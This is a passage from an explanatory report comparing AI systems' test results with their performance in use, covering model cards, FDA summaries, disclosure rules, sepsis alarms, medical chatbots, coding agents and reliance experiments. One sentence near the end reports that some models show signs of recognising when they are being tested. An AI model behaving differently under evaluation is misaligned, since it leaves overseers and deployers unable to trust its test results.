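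The sections that were present often contained little information. Only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections discussed results, and 37.8 per cent described the test data. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that about 4 per cent of all cards discussed a test result, although the method classified sentences and may have missed scores that appeared only in the cards' tables. Most of the results were totals for a whole test set, the form that misled the benefits office manager. In the limitations sections, 30.1 per cent discussed weaknesses of the data and 27.2 per cent weaknesses of the model. Another 11.6 per cent contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it can't help anyone decide which outputs to doubt because it applies equally to every case.

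Liang and colleagues then tested whether better cards affect how often people download a model. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

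In the batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.6 to 47.5, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. But the three weeks after the smaller batch also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday doesn't explain the difference. Detailed cards may increase downloads, but 42 models over a few weeks are too few to be sure.

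Even a firm result would be weak evidence about calibration, because downloads measure adoption and an informative card should put some people off. If a card lists handwriting as a weakness of the model, an office with mostly handwritten forms should avoid the model, and an office with typed forms should be more willing to try it. The study counted total downloads, which can't show whether a card brought in the right users or simply made the model look professional.

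### Summaries of medical devices

Developers can publish a model on Hugging Face without prior approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, reviews many medical devices before sale and publishes a summary of the evidence. Those summaries might therefore come closer to what a careful reader needs.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) audited the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 59 of the devices, or 45 per cent, the summary didn't give the number of cases in the test. For the other 71, the median was 300. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the test had the disease. If 60 of 300 patients had the disease and the device found 54 of them, its sensitivity was 90 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 80 to 95 per cent. At the lower end of that interval,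 the device would miss 20 per cent of patients with the disease, rather than 10 per cent.

The summaries also often lack information that would help a reader judge whether results would carry over to another hospital. Of the 130 devices, 93 had no public report of testing at more than one site. Only 17 summaries mentioned that the developer had considered performance in different demographic groups. Tests of 126 devices used only previously collected data, so the evidence did not include clinicians using the device on new patients.

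A larger and more recent audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covered 691 devices and suggests that the problem persisted as the market grew. Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study design, and about 95 per cent lacked demographic information. Only about a quarter gave the device's sensitivity, and slightly fewer its specificity. Some devices have neither figure because they don't sort patients into sick and healthy, such as those that sharpen an image. But for a device that does sort patients, a hospital needs both figures to work out what share of its alarms will be right.

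These audits cover only public information. The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more, and a supplier may share further results with a serious customer. An authorisation can therefore rest on better evidence than its summary suggests, though the hospital has to take that on trust.

### What the law requires suppliers to tell deployers

A US rule that requires much of the missing information is about to end. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the requirements for federal certification of electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who built the tool and paid for it, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs,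 according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a medical AI blog.

The rule had a large gap of its own. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must give a limited set of identified users plain-language descriptions, but it may mark some facts as unavailable. These include whether the tool was validated on data from outside the developer's own source, the results of any such validation, performance on local data and effects on patients' outcomes. A developer could therefore comply by reporting good results on data much like its training data and marking the rest as unavailable. The optional facts are more valuable to a hospital with different patients. An explicit "not available" still helps the hospital see what to ask about, whereas readers of an ordinary brochure may never notice that anything is missing.

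ONC decided in October 2026 to withdraw the requirement. Its original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" what it called the AI model card. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model card. The Government Accountability Office's review of the final rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirement is still in force in early December.

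The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the removal. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams.

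The commenters have the better argument on this point. Clinicians seldom open a model card during care, but that doesn't show whether the card is useful to the committee that decides whether to adopt the tool. The FDA doesn't fill the gap either, because many predictive tools in health records fall outside its device review. The costs to developers are real. ONC's parent department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, but that total covers far more than model cards. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to require them in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may not be able to.

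The European Union is slowly moving towards a duty of this kind. Its AI Act, published in 2024, imposes most of its demands on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products (Annex I) or for listed sensitive purposes, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits (Annex III). Article 13 requires providers of these systems to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and give relevant information about the test data.

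Article 26 places matching duties on the deployer. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor how the system runs, and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

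Together the two articles would give a benefits office a good deal of information, but Article 13 does not expressly require the number of test cases. Its provision on groups concerns groups of people, so it does not cover handwritten forms. A provider might have to disclose the weakness on handwriting as a circumstance that affects accuracy, but could perhaps do so with a sentence such as "accuracy may be lower on handwritten documents". The manager would then know to worry about handwritten forms, but not that the tool gets a third of them wrong.

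None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the rules for the purposes listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) regards the changes as mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that postponing them did not fix this.

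The law therefore guarantees a deployer very little in December 2026. The rule that covers an American hospital is about to lapse, and the one that covers a European benefits office won't bind its suppliers for another year. Until then, the benefits office will get whatever its contract provides for or the supplier chooses to publish, as will the hospital after December.

### The missing inputs

Suppliers can't be blamed for omitting the benefits office's case mix, base rate and clerks' unaided accuracy, because only the office could find these out. The danger is that the manager may not look for them, since nothing in a typical test record would prompt it.

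The facts about the test are harder for her to replace. If the supplier doesn't say how many forms it used, where they came from or what settings it chose, her only option is to run her own trial. Accuracy by kind of case is the most useful of the missing inputs, and often the easiest to supply. A supplier that has marked the tool's answers on 1,000 forms already has a result for each form, so it would only have to sort the forms into typed and handwritten and count the correct answers in each group.

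## How test results compare with performance in use

A system may perform worse in use than its test record suggests, even when the record is complete and the deployer reads it correctly. Researchers have measured this gap for several kinds of system by comparing test results with results from real cases or users. The gap ranges from almost nothing for a redesigned hospital alarm to 60 percentage points for chatbots that advised people about symptoms.

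### A hospital alarm before and after its redesign

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

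The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct.

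Much of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical signs of when the illness began. One of them, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that raises its score afterwards can look accurate without giving the doctor new information.

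Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the threshold can't explain the gap in AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds, and with a higher one the model would have caught even fewer cases than the 33 per cent it did catch. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that tests elsewhere produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures were therefore a fair guide for some hospitals and useless for others, and a hospital couldn't tell from them which group it was in.

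In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which addressed criticisms of the first. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients' records. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, figures that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) got from a video meeting with Epic staff. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they measured the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had just switched it on.

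| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's test predicted performance in use well. Wong and colleagues also ran the original version silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the new version's at every site, so the improvement didn't come from easier patients or a more lenient definition of sepsis.

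Local tuning may partly explain the match, since a model tuned on a hospital's past patients has already been fitted to a similar mix of cases. All four systems had tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. The alarms may also have inflated the results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt both. But sepsis rates at the four systems stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests this effect was small.

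Hospitals needed to know much more than the AUROC, even when it was accurate. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the alarms were false, mainly because sepsis is rare, as fraud was in the benefits office's checks. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases varied from 14 to 37 between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases, or raise many more alarms, than it expected.

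The 60 per cent also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm would have caught about 42 per cent of all cases there before they began.

Even the AUROC depends on whether researchers evaluate the model once per patient, for instance by its highest score during the stay, or treat every score as a separate prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction.

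### Chatbots and the people who use them

A chatbot's usefulness depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answers, but most tests of medical knowledge involve no users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with and without users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them descriptions of medical situations, such as a young man's sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

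The team randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. It also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group did so in 47 per cent, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

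| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points of the loss arose because relevant conditions never came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more because they came up but participants left them out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants supplied more later. Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, a chatbot mentioned 2.2 conditions, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 per cent were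 correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random.

Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these results. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. A health service that tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how well it worked with real people, and might have tried to fix the wrong weaknesses.

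Participants in the experiment were acting out somebody else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models tested are also now two years old, and today's are much stronger, but Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* says studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. Four versions either asked follow-up questions or required a longer conversation before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. They were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate than the version that let the user lead, so good design can recover some of the information that users leave out. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not the users' decisions, so it can't show whether people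 would still overlook the right suggestion. It also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far from the strongest model available.

Other researchers tested newer models without human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the measured rate of dangerously relaxed advice depended partly on the test's format. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models from July 2026 on scripted patient messages. It argues that medical benchmarks start after the hard part, which is getting a usable account of the problem from the patient. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the diagnosis that was eventually accepted for 66 of 80 new patients, using only the referral letter and the patient's history.

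None of these studies repeats the Oxford experiment with 2026 models and people making their own decisions. The 60-point gap was measured with models from 2024 and could be much smaller today.

### Coding agents and software maintainers

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. One common test, SWE-bench, uses 2,294 real problem reports from GitHub, a site where developers share and work on code. Hidden automated tests check each fix the agent writes. In real projects, an agent's change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that maintainers can merge into the software or reject.

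*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research which found that maintainers merge most pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that people revise nearly half of those before they are merged. An automated test has no category for work that is acceptable after an hour of corrections. A team that expected to use everything that passed its tests without changes would therefore underestimate how much time it would spend revising the agent's work.

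Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons that automated tests do not check. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers rejected only 1.1 per cent of the unsuccessful pull requests for introducing bugs or breaking compatibility. Another 3.3 per cent were too large to review, and 3.3 per cent had become obsolete. Less common reasons included unnecessary complexity and a lack of confidence in AI-written code. Developers had opened another 5.4 per cent only to trigger automated checks, not to have them merged.

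This comparison is less direct than those for sepsis and chatbots because the test scores and the maintainers' decisions concern different changes. In a direct comparison, maintainers would review the same fixes that had passed the tests. People also choose which of an agent's changes to submit, and if they discard the worst ones, the acceptance rate makes the agent look better than it is.

Acceptance of a pull request is an imperfect measure of its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's past dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers increased the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In a 2021 study, maintainers merged 37 per cent of pull requests from bots and 73 per cent of those from people. Some of that difference may reflect attitudes to bots, so a coding agent might have a lower acceptance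 rate than a person even if its code were equally good.

### An interviewing agent followed for five months

A test result can also go out of date. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews on nine aspects of performance, including delays, interruptions and sound quality.

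Between early May and early August, the agent's performance improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the average score hardly changed. A second reviewer had joined in late May and begun scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, his scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague's, which reduced the average by 0.34 standard deviations and hid most of the gain.

Zhang and Esposito could separate these effects because the original reviewer had scored part of every batch. They had to correct each measure separately, because the new reviewer was stricter than the original one about delays but flagged fewer critical failures. They estimate that performance rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Candidates' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which also suggests that performance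 improved.

Performance also changed when the firm's records showed no new release. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last release. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have changed. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether performance had shifted as much as it had after the most consequential release. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and comes from one agent whose performance moved in a few sudden steps. An organisation can easily take longer than five weeks to buy a system, so the test record may be out of date before anyone uses the system.

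An average score can also improve while critical failures become more common. After a release in April, the agent's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may account for some of these failures.

### Why results in use differ from test results

The cases a system handles in use may differ from the test cases, sometimes in ways that nobody can identify. Groh describes an attempt to rebuild two standard image-recognition benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent, and neither chance nor any obvious difference in the images explained it. Deployers should therefore allow for some fall in accuracy even when their cases look just like the supplier's. Known differences can have much larger effects. Groh cites an audit of commercial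 software that classified people's gender from photographs, in which error rates were under 1 per cent for light-skinned men and up to 35 per cent for dark-skinned women.

Testing an AI system on its own doesn't show how well people will perform when they use it, even if they are highly trained. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

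The surrounding software and working routines can cause failures that testing the model alone would not reveal. At micro1, 73 per cent of critical failures involved audio and video falling out of sync. In the sepsis study, a hospital that took longer to get blood counts had fewer usable scores in the first hour, even though the model was the same.

Both the system and the cases it handles change over time. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used data from 2013 to 2015, while the patients in the Michigan study were in hospital in 2018 and 2019.

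Tests can also measure the wrong thing, as with billing codes for sepsis. Micro1 had a similar problem when testing a version of its agent before release. Over several weeks, a reviewer's overall impression of the agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but its scores on the nine-part checklist stayed nearly perfect, so a record containing only those scores would not have revealed the decline.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more such signs in that model.

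Simply comparing a developer's figure with a figure from use can't separate these causes. Researchers need to hold some conditions fixed, as Wong and colleagues did by running both sepsis models on the same patients. A deployer can do something similar by running the supplier's test cases through its own installation. If the system scores as advertised, the installation is probably sound, and the deployer can look for the cause in its own cases, its users or the supplier's definition of success.

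### Which comparisons researchers publish

Buyers who choose the tool with the best test score should expect it to do slightly worse in use, even when every supplier tests honestly. Suppose ten form-checking tools are each right 95 per cent of the time in the long run, and each supplier tests its tool on 100 forms. The best of the ten scores will be about 98 per cent by luck alone, but the tool with that score will get about 95 per cent right in use. With 1,000 forms per test, the best score would be about 96 per cent.

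Published comparisons probably make larger gaps look more common than they are. Researchers have more reason to investigate a widely used tool that clinicians already doubt, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a confirmation of the supplier's claims. The Michigan result for Epic's first model became well known, for example, but the same model reached 0.83 elsewhere.

Some selection works in the opposite direction, by hiding poor results. A company that wasted money on a poor system may prefer not to say so, and organisations that reject a system after a short trial never produce a long-term result. The most trustworthy comparisons come from organisations that routinely check every prediction, as weather services do with hurricane forecasts, because nobody decides afterwards which results to count.

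## Experiments on stated accuracy

An accurate test record helps a deployer only if people respond to it sensibly. Researchers can isolate the effect of a stated accuracy figure by giving different people different figures for the same system.

### Five descriptions of the same predictions

In the first of three experiments, Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read information that included one dater's ratings of the date and what he or she valued in a partner. They predicted whether that dater wanted to see the other person again, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

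One group received no information about the model's accuracy. Each of the other groups read that it had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the people in a large set of earlier data, and saw a reminder of this with every prediction. After judging 20 dates, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. They then judged 20 more.

The team built four models that scored 60, 70, 90 and 95 per cent on a test set of 500 people, and used 40 dates on which all four gave the same answers. The four stated accuracy figures were therefore all true, even though every group saw identical predictions. A deployer comparing products could face the same situation, since two suppliers' honest test scores might be 35 points apart even though their products are equally good on the cases that reach its office.

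Before the feedback screen, people followed the model more often if they had seen a high accuracy figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between people in the switch fraction, or how often they switched to the model's answer (eta squared = 0.061), and for 3.6 per cent of the variation in the agreement fraction. These effects are modest, but each person's switch fraction depends only on the dates where she first disagreed with the model. With so few cases, chance alone produces a lot of variation that stated accuracy cannot explain.

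People who saw a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more than those who saw 60 per cent, 70 per cent or no figure, but there were few detectable differences within either group. If deployers respond in the same way, a supplier whose tool scores 70 per cent loses little by leaving the figure out. The result also qualifies the finding in *Misplaced Trust* that four kinds of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations, since a low accuracy figure had no such effect here.

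Half the participants earned an extra 10 cents for each correct final answer, on top of a flat $1.50. This made no detectable difference.

After the feedback screen, the effect of stated accuracy on the switch fraction fell to 0.014, less than a quarter of its earlier size. People who had seen 70 per cent no longer differed detectably from those who had seen 90 or 95, but some differences remained between those who had seen 60 per cent and those who had seen 90 or 95.

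Participants therefore gave a lot of weight to 20 cases. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58 to 92 per cent, while a test on 500 cases is precise to within about four points. If the 20 dates were typical of the test data, people should have relied mainly on the stated figure. But if a deployer's cases differ from the supplier's, a small local sample may be the better guide. Yin and colleagues recognise both possibilities, and warn that people may wrongly lose trust in an accurate model after a poor start. If 50 handlers in an office each used a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, about two of them would see it get 15 or fewer of their first 20 cases right, purely by chance.

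### When the stated figure stopped mattering

The second experiment tested whether stated accuracy still matters when people see a model do very well or very badly. Its 757 new participants read that the model was either 60 or 90 per cent accurate. On the first 20 dates, the model was right either 55 or 100 per cent of the time. In the third experiment, 1,042 participants were told the model was either 50 or 90 per cent accurate and saw it perform at 55, 80 or 100 per cent. They all saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, so Yin and colleagues could compare people who had seen the model perform differently.

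| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Did the stated figure still affect reliance after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | yes, weakly |
| Second | 60% or 90% | 100% | yes |
| Second | 60% or 90% | 55% | not detectably |
| Third | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | yes |

In the third experiment, people who had seen the model do better followed it more, whichever figure they had read at the start.

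The results of the second and third experiments seem to conflict on what happens after people see a model get only 55 per cent right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because the stated figures were 30 points apart in the second experiment and 40 in the third, and only the larger gap was enough to produce a detectable effect. Sample size is unlikely to be the reason, since there were about 190 people per group in the second experiment and 175 in the third. Another possibility is that people have good reason to ignore a model altogether if they read that it is 50 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions, because a coin would do as well. In either case, the second experiment shows only that the effect became too small to detect, not that it disappeared.

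### Adding the model's confidence in each case

An accuracy figure is the same for every case, but many systems also give a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. These scores could help operators decide which answers to follow. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested both together on 1,224 people, again using speed dates. The stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, and the observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55 or 95 per cent. The model's confidence scores were either all between 50 and 80 per cent or all between 80 and 100 per cent.

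Participants also rated how likely each prediction was to be correct. The table gives the effects after feedback as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Belief that predictions were correct | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | 0.56 | none detected | none detected | none detected |
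| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

People believed the predictions more when confidence scores were high, but did not follow them more often. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour. As in the second experiment by Yin and colleagues, stated accuracy affected switching mainly when observed accuracy was high.

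Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also think the confidence scores may have influenced the belief ratings directly, because participants saw a score between 0 and 1 and then rated their belief on the same scale. If so, the large effect on belief may partly come from how the question was asked.

The experiment is a weak test of whether confidence scores help people decide which cases to trust a model on. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, whereas a claims handler might see 55 per cent on one claim and 98 per cent on the next. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found that people trust a model more on cases where its confidence is higher. The scores in the later experiment were also not very informative, since only one of the four models that supplied them had scores that correlated significantly with being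 right on the 40 dates, so participants who ignored them may have lost little.

### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Operators may never see the supplier's accuracy figure, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people judge a model in this situation. They suspected that people judge it by how often it agrees with them on the answers they feel sure of.

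Lu and Yin first ran a pilot study to find 20 speed dates on which at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer and felt confident in it. The majority was right on 14 of them. Lu and Yin then set the predictions of three imaginary models so that each was also right on 14 dates, but the three agreed with the majority at different rates.

| Model | Agreed with the majority (of 20) | Right where the majority was right (of 14) | Right where the majority was wrong (of 6) |
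|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The 301 participants each worked with one of these models and received no feedback. They then judged ten harder dates, for which all three models gave the same predictions. People who had worked with the high-agreement model switched to its answers more often than those with the low-agreement model (Cohen's d = 0.49). They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models were equally accurate.

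This habit works well for people who are nearly always right when they feel sure, but participants relied most on the model that shared the majority's mistakes. That model was wrong on all six questions that most people got wrong, while the low-agreement model answered them correctly. People with the high-agreement model also followed its wrong answers more on the harder dates. A benefits office whose clerks all overlook the same kind of omission could therefore prefer a tool that overlooks it too.

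In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50 or 80 per cent. Participants relied more on the model when its accuracy was higher, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect. This is a good argument for giving operators even a crude accuracy figure. However, the figure described cases the participants had just worked on, and a supplier's figure from elsewhere may be less effective.

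A third experiment, with 402 people, tested whether the effect of agreeing or disagreeing with the model on reliance depends on how sure people are. When people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing on other such cases made them rely on it less. When they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about, disagreeing on cases they felt sure about had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore overlook a warning sign. The evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments because the researchers had to exclude almost a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

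### Cases unlike the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people respond to cases that differ from a model's training data. They trained one model to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release and another to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, both using only data on defendants in their mid-twenties or older. They trained a third to identify people's professions from longer online biographies. For each task, 1,296 participants judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it (younger defendants or shorter biographies).

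| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The first model was no more accurate than unaided people on younger defendants. If a supplier reported its accuracy as 68.4 per cent, a court might wrongly expect it to beat unaided people by several points on all defendants.

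In the two tasks about defendants, participants' answers matched the model's roughly 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. This does not show that people noticed the problem. Agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so the model's answers and people's own judgements were less alike for younger defendants. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw the predictions showed no significant fall. For professions, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because the short biographies left people less sure of their own answers.

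The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people notice when a model is working outside its training data. Liu and colleagues varied what explanations the groups received and when, but did not test whether a warning about unfamiliar cases would help. They also did not vary a stated accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would make people less alert to such cases.

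### Do people overrate themselves?

In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as the model on the first 20 dates. Almost everyone else would have scored higher by always following it. Yet in every group, when people disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer less than 60 per cent of the time on average.

One explanation is that people overestimate how good they are at the task. Someone who believes she is right 80 per cent of the time has no reason to defer to a model with a stated accuracy of 70 per cent. Roughly nine in ten of the people who saw the 70 per cent figure were no more accurate than that themselves, but they followed the model about as often as people who saw no figure. *Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, likewise argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

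Yin and colleagues also examined how people's reliance on the model changed after the feedback screen. The results fit best with people comparing their own score with the model's observed accuracy. Agreement with the model rose in every group, including those who had read that its accuracy was 90 or 95 per cent and then saw 80. If people mainly compared the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, those groups should have relied on it less. Some participants had scored above the model's stated 60 or 70 per cent but below its observed 80, and they too tended to follow it more. They should have followed it less if they were comparing their own score with the stated accuracy.

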